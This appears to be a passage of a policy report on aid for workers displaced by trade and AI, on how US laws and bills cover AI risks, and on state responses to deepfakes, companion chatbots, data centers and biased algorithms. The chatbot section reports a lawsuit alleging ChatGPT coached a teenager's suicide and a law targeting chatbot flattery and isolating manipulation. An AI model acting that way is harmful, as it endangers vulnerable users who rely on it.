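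The usual evidence was that the employer's sales or output had fallen while competing imports rose, or that the employer had moved the work abroad. Workers could also qualify if their employer supplied a company whose workers had already qualified, or did further work on that company's products. Investigators could subpoena a company's confidential records. A group that was turned down had 30 days to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to appeal to a special trade court.

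A successful petition covered everyone who lost a job at that workplace between one year before the petition and two years after the decision. This largely solved the free-rider problem, because three people could win aid for a whole factory.

In the second stage, each worker applied for benefits at a local job center. Income support was available only to workers who had been with the employer for at least 26 of the previous 52 weeks, were entitled to unemployment benefits and, in most cases, enrolled in training. They could receive up to 130 weeks of payments, including ordinary unemployment benefits.

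The first stage, the petition, excluded roughly three million workers. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) reports that petitions filed between 1974 and 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers, and that the department approved about 63% of them. Petitions from companies had an approval rate 22 percentage points higher than petitions from state career centers, possibly because companies have the sales figures and know where they have moved production, although they may also file only when they expect to win. Luck also mattered, since some investigators approved far more petitions than their colleagues did in the same industry.

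### Sixty years of expansion and retreat

The original test was much stricter. Under the 1962 law, imports resulting from trade agreements had to be the major cause of the job loss. Workers filed 26 petitions in about the first six years, and all failed. Equitable Growth blames the wording of the law, an even stricter reading of it by the commission in charge, and apparent neglect by the White House.

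In 1974 Congress loosened the eligibility test and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. According to the Congressional Research Service, the number of workers certified each year rose from about 59,000 in fiscal year 1975 to nearly 600,000 in 1980. Equitable Growth puts the 1980 figure at nearly 700,000. Costs also rose, and in 1981 Congress approved President Ronald Reagan's proposal to reduce benefits. Reagan's officials also judged petitions more harshly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982, a change too large and sudden to reflect only differences between the layoffs. So few workers applied afterward that one expert suspected many workers thought the program no longer existed.

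Congress extended TAA to more suppliers in 2002 and to service workers in 2009, when it also made wage insurance for older workers permanent. Partly because of a deep recession, the number of workers certified reached about 280,000 in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980.

The law that renewed the program in 2015 also set dates for shrinking and ending it. Service workers lost eligibility in July 2021, and a year later the department had to stop investigating petitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). The House passed two bills that would have extended the program, but neither became law. Workers kept applying, and by December 9, 2024, there were 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers that the department could not investigate, according to the fact sheet *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program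 Termination* (2024).

Congress had usually renewed TAA alongside bills to expand trade. Presidents wanted those bills, so legislators who cared about displaced workers could demand TAA's renewal in return. They lost much of this leverage once presidents stopped asking Congress to approve new trade agreements. Supporters of aid for workers displaced by AI have even less, because employers don't need a vote in Congress to start using AI.

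### How many workers it reached

From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Equitable Growth contrasts these figures with the loss of as many as two million jobs to the China shock in the early to mid-2000s.

The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because the TAA figures are yearly and the two million job losses are a total for several years. If those losses were spread over eight years, about 250,000 workers lost jobs each year. The program then covered about half as many workers as lost jobs, and about a fifth as many entered training. Even this comparison overstates TAA's reach, since some of the workers it covered had lost their jobs to imports from other countries.

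Proving cause was only one obstacle. Hyman cites an estimate that only 25% to 45% of workers offered TAA benefits used them. Some never heard that they qualified, and others didn't want the training or couldn't find a good course.

TAA also excluded people who kept their jobs but earned less because of imports, unless their hours and wages had fallen by more than 20%. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's *The China Syndrome* (2013) found that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered pay outside manufacturing by about 0.76%, or $275 a year for an average worker, probably because laid-off factory workers were competing for jobs and had less to spend in local shops. In the paper's estimates, lower pay among people who still had jobs made up about a third of the total loss of earnings. TAA thus missed a harm that was diffuse even within the places the China shock hit hardest.

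### Where the money came from

Most of the government money that reached these places came from other programs. Autor and colleagues estimated how much annual government payments per resident rose for each additional $1,000 of import exposure:

| Program | Increase per resident | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18.27 | 32% |
| Social Security retirement | $10.00 | 17% |
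| Social Security disability | $8.40 | 15% |
| Income assistance, including food aid | $7.20 | 12% |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 | 6% |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 | 6% |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 | 0.4% |
| Other | $6.50 | 11% |
| **Total** | **$57.73** | **100%** |

Several of these estimates, including the one for TAA, are imprecise, but even the top of TAA's 95% confidence interval is only about 56 cents. Disability payments rose more than 30 times as much as TAA payments. The total increase was also small compared with the loss of wages and salaries, about $549 a year per working-age adult.

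People could qualify for the larger programs without proving that imports had caused their troubles. Eligibility depended on whether they were old, disabled, poor or out of work, which officials could establish much more easily. But these programs were a poor substitute for help in finding another job, since someone who moves from a factory to disability benefits has an income but may never work again.

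### Whether the program helped

TAA's failure to reach many workers would matter little if it did not help those it reached, and the most widely cited evaluation seemed to show that it did them more harm than good. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), prepared for the Department of Labor, compared participants with similar unemployed workers who had not taken part. After four years, the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the time spent in training. Equitable Growth reports that the study put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited the evaluation as a reason to let the program expire.

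Hyman reached a much more favorable conclusion by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. The department assigned petitions mainly by who was available, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could have different chances of approval. Using records on about 300,000 workers, Hyman estimated that approved workers gave up about $10,000 in income while training but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. The yearly gain had disappeared by then, perhaps because the skills they learned had become obsolete.

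The two studies' results differ partly because of timing. The participants in the 2012 evaluation lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, trained for up to two or three years, and then looked for work during the worst recession in decades. Many people in the comparison group had started looking before it began. The evaluation also followed workers for only four years, too short a time to include much of the benefit that Hyman found. And people who choose two years of training may differ from those who don't in ways the data don't capture. Hyman's study reduced this problem by using differences between the investigators who handled workers' cases, since workers could not choose their investigator.

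Hyman's evidence is more convincing on whether TAA raised earnings, but it doesn't show that the program was good value for money. Hyman estimates an annual rate of return between 0% and 9.1% and considers this a lower bound. The sample mostly represents rural factories, so the results may not apply to office workers displaced by AI.

Hyman measures the effect of TAA on workers whose approval depended on which investigator they got, because the evidence that trade caused their job losses was debatable. These workers gained from TAA, so a stricter test of cause would have turned away people the program could help.

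Wage insurance may work better for older workers. Under TAA, it paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to $10,000 in total. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would get $5,000 a year, without having to train. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used a sample of 76,500 workers to compare those just old enough to qualify with those slightly too young. Because disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, the study used workers with rejected petitions to separate the two effects.

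Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, though the effect disappeared after four. Eligible workers earned over $18,000 more in those four years than workers just too young to qualify, who averaged $68,630. Higher tax revenue and lower unemployment payments more than covered the program's cost. But Hyman and colleagues warn that a much larger program could have different effects, presumably because the people it helped might take jobs that others would have gotten. The results also come from people near 50, so they are weak evidence about 22-year-olds.

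### Votes and requests for tariffs

TAA's supporters hoped it would reduce opposition to trade as well as help workers, and there is some evidence that it did. Voters punish presidents more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, but Margalit (2011) found that between 2000 and 2004 this penalty was smaller in areas where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for aid. Kim and Pelc, in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, found that counties with a history of successful TAA petitions made fewer requests for protection from imports. Rejected petitions had no such effect. Equitable Growth reports that Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump received a slightly smaller share of the 2016 vote in counties where TAA petitions had higher approval rates.

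These findings are consistent with one another, but counties with high approval rates may differ from others in ways that also affect politics. For instance, more of their companies may help former employees apply. Margalit did rule out one alternative explanation, that officials rejected more petitions in places that already leaned Democratic. But it is hard to tell from such comparisons whether voters were responding to gratitude for aid or anger at being refused it. If anger is the main reason, a program that promises help and then rejects many applicants could be worse for an incumbent than no program.

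The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if the purpose of TAA was to buy support for trade, it failed. That could be true even if the three studies are right, because aid may have calmed people in the places that got it but reached too few people to change national politics. The studies also rely on petitions, so they can't show the views of workers who lost their jobs and never applied.

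### Proving that AI took a job

Members of Congress and AI companies have pointed to TAA as a model for helping workers displaced by AI. Some workers would easily pass a similar test of what caused their job loss. If a company closes a call center and gives the work to a chatbot, an investigator could treat the closure much like a move abroad.

Most cases would be harder. Suppose an accounting firm gives its 100 clerks an AI tool that makes them faster. Over the next year the firm's revenue grows by 10%, it lays off ten clerks, and it doesn't replace another 15 who leave. In a typical import case, an investigator could check whether the employer's sales had fallen and competing imports had risen. But this firm's sales have gone up, and there is no equivalent of customs data for the work its software does. The firm may also have lost a client or hired too many people the year before. Its managers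 might not know how many of the ten they would have kept without AI.

The ten clerks could petition together, but if 900 employers each replace one worker with AI, no workplace has the three displaced workers needed to file a petition. The people who would have filled the 15 vacancies could not meet the 26-week requirement, because they never worked for the firm.

A looser standard of proof would not necessarily solve the problem either. If AI had to be the major cause of a layoff, few workers could prove it, as in the 1960s, and the program would reject nearly everyone. If AI only had to be an important cause, almost any office worker could argue that it was once most offices use AI, and the program would spend money investigating claims but reject almost none.

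The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed a compromise for automation. The Department of Labor would keep a list of affected occupations, and officials would consider it along with information about the particular job loss, so workers would not have to prove everything themselves. But the list would help some people in listed occupations who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI, and it would miss people who lost jobs to AI in unlisted occupations.

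### Aid regardless of cause

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to help everyone who loses a job. In 1973, President Richard Nixon proposed phasing out TAA and offering more generous unemployment benefits to all workers, but Congress expanded TAA instead.

Equitable Growth favors making most aid universal, with additional help for workers who face special difficulties because of AI. Targeted aid can be slow. Some workers waited months or years for TAA, and long unemployment does lasting damage to earnings and health. Targeted aid can also be unfair, because a program for victims of AI could give a well-paid analyst much more help than a cleaner who lost a job for some other reason and needs the money more. The China shock adds a third reason for universal aid, since nearly all the additional aid came through programs that didn't require workers to show that imports had harmed them.

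The main objection to a universal program is its cost. Many people lose jobs in an ordinary year and soon find others, and the program would pay some of them for losses they could have managed without help. A government with a fixed budget might then have to give everyone less, including workers whose whole occupation is disappearing. This objection is strongest for long training courses and weakest for wage insurance, which pays only people who have taken a lower-paid job.

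It is less clear whether universal aid or aid tied to one cause of job loss would be politically stronger. Universal aid spreads benefits and costs widely, so by Wilson's reasoning nobody has a strong incentive to fight for it. TAA had a more specific group of beneficiaries, but that did not save it. Unions disparaged it as "burial insurance" and put more effort into preventing job losses. Voters may not insist that aid be tied to a particular cause, since most explanations for the plant closure in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment barely changed support for financial help.

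Even universal aid for people who lose jobs would miss a graduate who would have been hired if not for AI, because unemployment benefits and wage insurance both depend on past earnings. Helping that graduate would require a program open to anyone looking for work, such as training or subsidized jobs.

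## Which AI risks laws and official documents cover

Researchers needed decades of records to find out which workers TAA had missed. AI policy is too new to have such records, but researchers can count how often laws, bills and other official documents address each kind of risk. US federal documents mention most social and economic risks much less often than technical ones. Several of the best-covered risks are also diffuse, however, so this gap may not reflect neglect of diffuse harms.

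### Counting federal documents

Hung and colleagues drew their 684 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The archive includes most federal laws and regulations on AI proposed or enacted since 2020, along with most executive orders and some agency papers. The study stops at January 20, 2026.

The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score how well each document covered 24 risks. A brief mention without specific measures counted as "minimal" coverage. "Good" coverage required clear measures against the risk, typically at least a paragraph. The researchers then calculated each risk's breadth, the share of all documents that mention it, and its depth, the share of those documents that give it good coverage. For example, 36 documents mention inequality and job quality, a breadth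 of 5%, and seven of the 36 give it good coverage, a depth of 19%.

The table shows 12 of the 24 risks. The last column gives each risk's mean severity rating from the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Documents that mention it (breadth) | Documents with good coverage (depth) | Expert severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 (22%) | Below top five |
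| Governance failure | 267 (39%) | 107 (40%) | Below top five |
| Competitive dynamics (a race to release AI) | 251 (37%) | 41 (16%) | 3.49 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 (26%) | Below top five |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19%) | 50 (38%) | Below top five |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 (33%) | 3.49 |
| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 (27%) | 3.44 |
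| Pollution of the information ecosystem (loss of shared facts) | 41 (6%) | 12 (29%) | Below top five |
| Toxic content | 38 (6%) | 17 (45%) | Below top five |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 (5%) | 7 (19%) | Below top five |
| Power centralization | 21 (3%) | 1 (5%) | 3.47 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 (2%) | 0 (0%) | Below top five |

The experts also rated the severity of weapons and cyberattacks at 3.49. The table omits that risk because an appendix to the federal study puts the risk's description under the label for fraud, so it is unclear which count belongs to which risk.

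The language model probably made some mistakes. Researchers chose it after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents, and according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, a systematic check of its accuracy is still under way. A few errors could easily reverse the ranking of power centralization and devaluation of human effort, which are five documents apart, but they are unlikely to explain why about 20 times as many documents mention system security as mention devaluation.

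Three of the risks concern the reliability of information. Documents mention deliberate campaigns most often (130), followed by false information that AI systems spread by accident (91) and the loss of shared facts (41). All three can affect almost everyone, so the number of victims doesn't explain the order, but how easily each harm can be traced to someone might. Someone is behind a deliberate campaign, and an accidental falsehood may lead back to the company whose system produced it, but the loss of shared facts has no single culprit. The comparison is imperfect because the category for deliberate campaigns also includes surveillance and censorship.

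### Comparing documents with expert ratings

The experts rated severity over the five years to 2030. Assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, they rated false information and power centralization among the five most severe risks. The top five scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49, so their exact order means little.

Experts gave two of the risks similar chances of reaching catastrophic scale, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses: 18.0% for power centralization and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. Yet 251 documents mention competitive dynamics and only 21 mention power centralization. Both risks threaten society as a whole, so diffuseness doesn't explain the twelvefold difference well. A more likely explanation is that officials find it easier to agree about racing a rival than about who should hold wealth and power. Hung and colleagues similarly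 suggest that documents rarely deal with power centralization and inequality because these risks raise questions of values and distribution that people disagree about.

Another comparison fits the claim about diffuse harms better. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Equal shares (21.6%) chose dangerous capabilities and the loss of shared facts, but three times as many federal documents mention dangerous capabilities as mention the loss of shared facts.

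For each economic sector, Hung and colleagues convert experts' ratings of its vulnerability to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents on a given risk that mention the sector. They warn that the two quantities are not directly comparable, and that the results can only rank sectors, not measure how much governance is missing. The same caution applies to subtracting each risk's share of documents from its severity score to find the most neglected risk.

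The same method would convert false information's severity score of 3.44 to (3.44 − 1) / 4, or 0.61. Since 13% of documents mention false information, its gap would be 0.61 − 0.13, or 0.48. To close that gap, 61% of all federal AI documents would have to mention false information, and there is no reason to think that is the right share. The four risks with scores in the table also have almost identical severity, so ranking them by gap would reverse their ranking by document count.

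The severity score isn't proportional to expected harm either. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, it is an average of the five levels, weighted by how likely experts think each one is. Suppose one risk is certain to cause "substantial" financial loss (level 3, at most $100 million). Another has an even chance of causing negligible loss (level 1) or catastrophic loss (level 5, at least $100 billion). Both score 3, but the second has an expected loss of at least $50 billion, 500 times the most that the first could cost. Dividing the number of documents by the severity score would therefore not show whether a risk is underweighted.

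### Exceptions to the pattern

Governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI, gets detailed coverage in 107 documents, more than any other risk. Yet it is so diffuse that hardly anyone could name a loss it caused them.

Part of this may be a coding error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier analysis of the same archive, disregarded the high rank of governance failure because the language model didn't understand the category well enough. Hung and colleagues' coding rules count a document only if it describes how governance might fail, not just how it should work. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative still warns that its language-model coding tends to overstate coverage in documents that use the language of governance.

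Officials also have their own reasons to write about governance failure. Public administration appears in 392 of the documents and national security in 415. Weak oversight and insecure software cause problems for the agencies themselves, which can act on them even if no voter complains. A risk that is spread thinly across the public can therefore also harm a concentrated, well-organized group inside the government.

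Toxic content, which includes hate speech and child sexual abuse material, seems to be the opposite exception, because it can severely harm identifiable people but only 38 documents mention it. However, its depth of 45% is the highest of any risk, and more documents cover it in detail than cover the loss of shared facts, inequality or power centralization. The count probably leaves out many documents on intimate deepfakes, because the researchers' list of risks puts humiliating and sexual imagery under fraud and targeted manipulation. Toxic content is therefore weaker evidence against the claim about diffuse harms than its low count suggests.

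Privacy is harder to reconcile with the idea that diffuse harms draw weaker responses. A company can leak the data of millions of people who never notice any consequences, yet 184 documents mention the risk. Hung and colleagues point out that privacy and system security fit established regulatory categories, so officials already have models for rules about them. Officials have no such model for the devaluation of human effort.

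Some risks may get little coverage because they are new. Only 38 documents mention AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and nine mention harm from AI agents interacting with one another. Such harms could be sudden and severe, but officials have little experience with them to draw on when writing rules.

Hung and colleagues conclude that harms tend to get little coverage when they are complex, indirect or cumulative, or when nobody is clearly responsible. Many diffuse harms fit that description, but privacy harms can affect millions of people and still get attention. Coverage in the table seems to depend less on the number of victims than on whether there is a familiar kind of rule and someone to apply it to.

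### What a mention is worth

These figures count a bill that never passes the same as a law, even though a legislator can introduce a bill to please voters without expecting it to pass. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that a separate analysis of the archive examined 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, so most of the 684 documents are probably something else, such as bills or agency papers.

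Even an enacted law that mentions AI may do nothing about its harms. One document in the study, a section of a flood forecasting law, creates a research fellowship and mentions AI as a possible subject. The study gives this section the same weight as a major executive order.

The archive can also understate coverage, because it leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but relatively few AI documents mention the industry, so it has the largest gap between vulnerability and attention in the study. But finance is already heavily regulated, and many of its rules may apply when a bank uses AI.

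This omission matters especially for economic harms. A count of AI documents leaves out the general programs that provided most of the aid after the China shock, and those programs would also help some people who lose work to AI. The count of 36 documents on inequality and job quality therefore probably understates what the government would do for displaced workers. It is better evidence that officials have written few policies specifically about AI and work.

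### State laws

The federal study also leaves out the states, which enacted 159 AI laws and 37 data center laws in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). By July 1, 2026, they had enacted another 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws, compared with 121 and 27 by the same date a year earlier.

The total for all of 2026 will be higher. California's legislature passed another group of AI bills after Brennen's count, and by mid-September the governor had signed several on chatbots and independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). In December the technology trade association CCIA (2026) described state regulation of AI as still expanding.

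The number of AI laws depends on what counts as one. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, count roughly 100 for 2025, in 38 states. They also report that, in the five most common topic areas, New York legislators considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas legislators considered 41 and passed more than a quarter.

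The largest group of bills in 2025, about 20%, dealt with how state agencies buy and use AI. Consumer protection came next with 113 bills, followed by transparency and labeling with 91. Child safety and biometrics, a category that includes deepfakes, were also in the top five. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa conclude that states first govern their own use of AI and then regulate harms that are "easy to see and enforce." That pattern would favor visible harms with a clear culprit. The transparency bills fit it less well, since their purpose is often to reveal what people could not otherwise see.

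States have since focused even more on specific harms. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that bills regulating AI across many industries, already uncommon in 2025, became even rarer in 2026. Legislators instead wrote separate bills for health care, chatbots, pricing and other uses. Brennen reports a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, including in Colorado, which greatly narrowed its 2024 law. Meanwhile, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and at least six restricting health insurers' use of AI.

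At most about 14% of the more than 100 chatbot bills had become law by July, though some states were still in session when Brennen counted. That is not far above the rate for AI bills in general in 2025, when states enacted roughly 100 of more than 1,000. The issue's popularity is clearer from how many legislators took it up than from how often they succeeded.

The shift toward specific harms may partly reflect federal pressure. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also listed kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including those on child safety and data centers. State legislators who wanted to avoid a lawsuit therefore had a reason to choose these topics, whether the harms were diffuse or concentrated. Brennen thinks both topics would probably have attracted attention anyway.

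States sometimes act on small, widespread losses, as they have with pricing. Some companies use personal data and software to estimate how much each customer will pay, which may cost a shopper only a few dollars at a time. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call scrutiny of this practice probably the fastest-growing trend in state AI policy. New York passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to tell customers about it, and Connecticut and Nebraska have since enacted laws on AI-enabled dynamic pricing, in which prices change with conditions such as demand. Customers may not notice that they are paying more than others, but every sale has an identifiable seller, and legislators can extend long-standing state consumer protection laws.

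California and New York also enacted laws on frontier AI in 2025, and Illinois has since done the same, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An AI system that cost 100 million people $20 each would do $2 billion of damage, but the damage would not meet this definition if it came from thousands of separate incidents.

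## Intimate deepfakes, companion chatbots, data centers and biased algorithms compared

Following particular harms from the first victims to the final vote helps explain why legislators passed laws, which a count of laws can't do. In the United States, intimate deepfakes, companion chatbots and data centers each led to new laws within a few years of becoming a public issue. Biased algorithms also hurt particular people, but states have retreated from regulating them.

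### Intimate deepfakes

On October 2, 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, found out from a friend's texts that someone had used AI to make photos of her and two friends look like nudes. Within a day, fake images of nine girls were going around her high school, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). The same month, 15-year-old Francesca Mani of New Jersey learned that classmates had made similar images of her.

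*Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) reports that schools and social media companies met both girls' complaints with silence or indifference. Berry's mother contacted Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, whose office drafted the TAKE IT DOWN Act. By then Snapchat had refused for nearly a year to remove one of the images, according to AM 920 The Answer's *President Trump signs Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes*. Berry and Mani testified at a Senate hearing in Texas and spent hours talking to congressional offices and reporters.

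Very few legislators objected to the idea, but the bill needed luck and a powerful sponsor. In December 2024 its supporters added it to a spending deal, which collapsed when Elon Musk and Donald Trump opposed it. A month later Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which gave him far more control over which bills moved forward. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025, Melania Trump campaigned for it in March, and the House approved it in April by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on May 19, less than 20 months after Berry got those texts.

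The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime, in most cases, to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal provisions mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", the act's term for deepfakes, but the section on removal mentions only the former. A court could therefore conclude that platforms don't have to remove deepfakes, although the act's definitions suggest otherwise.

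Civil liberties groups were the main opponents. Twelve organizations warned the Senate that people would use the act to get lawful images and speech taken down. Meta and Snapchat supported the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that also supported it, told Chow that companies accepted it largely because it did not change Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from civil suits over what their users post.

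The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could begin enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026. By the next day it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America, and in September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Warnings fall short of penalties, but few responses to AI harms have gone even this far after being enacted.

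### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots hold long personal conversations with users, some of whom come to treat them as friends or romantic partners. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued in October 2024, in the first widely reported lawsuit over a death linked to a companion chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him.

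Conversations with companion chatbots are private, so a family may not know about them until a child has died. But they leave a transcript that shows the product, the company and what was written, though it can't establish how much the chatbot contributed to a suicide.

Bereaved parents became the most prominent campaigners. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that legislators heard "heart-wrenching stories" from them. California and New York enacted companion chatbot laws in 2025, and California's came about a year after the Setzer lawsuit. The laws require companies to warn users that a chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

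Brennen reports that eight of the 14 state laws that followed by July 2026 came from Republican-controlled states and six from Democratic-controlled states. The parties disagreed mainly over details, with Republicans favoring stricter age checks and more parental oversight. Eichen and Leong, in *Chatbot laws*, count only 11 states with chatbot laws as of June, including California and New York. They may define the category more narrowly. Their list omits Tennessee, for example, which prohibited AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals.

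Oregon's law requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. It also lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Fixed damages make it easier to bring a case over an injury that is hard to value in dollars. A legislature could also set fixed damages for someone who has lost only $10.

In September 2026 California adopted a stricter law named after Adam Raine. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows his mother, Maria, between two legislators, holding his photograph at an event for the new laws. Adam's Law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies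 can be liable if they don't take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates users from friends and family.

A year earlier, OpenAI had opposed state regulation of AI. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the company instead negotiated with the bill's sponsors, sometimes heatedly, and ended up praising the result. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part, and Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. The companies' involvement makes it hard to tell how much the law reflects the families' demands and how much it reflects what the companies would accept. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026) reports that New York also widened its restrictions in October.

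### Data centers

Gradient Flow, an AI newsletter, describes a data center complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that is about two miles long. People nearby hear constant humming and buzzing. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that residents of other towns also worry about water, farmland and strain on the power grid.

The most visible complaint about data centers is not necessarily about their largest harm. According to Gradient Flow, many newer data centers recycle their cooling water, and some use less water than nearby golf courses. Their demand for electricity is a more serious problem. A strong political response to data centers therefore doesn't prove that every harm people complain about is large.

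*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the current opposition to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led community groups challenged pollution from a facility built by Elon Musk's company xAI. No single victim or event started a national campaign, so it is difficult to say how long the response took, but it grew quickly once it began. Fortune (2025) reported that data centers were already an issue in the November 2025 elections. By August 2026, local opposition had grown enough to bring President Trump to the industry's defense, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

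For about 15 years, state laws on data centers had done little except give them tax breaks. Many of the 28 data center laws that states enacted in the first half of 2026 instead gave states more control. Oklahoma required electric companies to charge data centers for the costs they cause, and Idaho limited where the centers could get cooling water. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on new construction, but the governor vetoed it.

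States have been slower to end the tax breaks. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, reports that legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict the breaks, but only eight states passed any. Texas loses more than $1 billion a year, or roughly $30 per resident. Residents don't get a bill for that loss, so the tax breaks are close to Wilson's client politics.

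Voters had a more direct say on November 3, 2026, when 41 local measures in ten states concerned data centers, by CNBC's count, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that favored limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the results:

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
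| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 |
| Approved other binding limits | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a binding measure that favored data centers | 6 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Nine of the 40 victories thus had no legal force. The measures were also far from nationally representative. Ohio held 21 of them, and citizens rather than officials had proposed more than half, presumably in places where opposition was already strong. Still, six earlier local votes went the same way, and 71% of Ohioans in an October poll favored a temporary statewide halt to construction, so the opposition extends well beyond the neighbors of existing sites.

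Electricity bills help explain why. Data center noise affects only people who live nearby, but a utility can pass on the cost of new power lines to every household it serves. This harm is small per person and spread over millions of people, yet governments have responded to it. Oklahoma's law is meant to protect all customers, and in March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* asked Congress to ensure that new data centers don't raise household bills. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mahoney that voters brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door.

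People see their electricity bill every month and can blame data centers when it rises, although data centers are not the only cause. Bill payers may also have benefited from the efforts of people with more at stake. Neighbors who fought a data center because of its noise had good reason to tell the rest of the county that it might raise their bills.

### Biased algorithms

Colorado enacted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, a year before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Colorado law covered AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators did respond to this harm, but they later retreated. Colorado narrowed its law in 2026, and similar efforts elsewhere failed.

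The groups at risk are easier to identify than the individual victims. Suppose a hiring program rejects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 equally qualified white applicants. Ten Black applicants have lost a chance because of bias, but none of the 60 can show that they are among the ten. Each receives only a rejection, as most applicants do. Someone with records on all 200 applicants could detect the bias, but the applicants don't have those records.

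Researchers and reporters have had to find such records themselves. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed a score that courts used to predict who would commit new crimes, and found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Colorado passed its law eight years later, a much longer gap than for deepfakes or chatbots. No victim of a biased algorithm has become as well known as Elliston Berry or Adam Raine.

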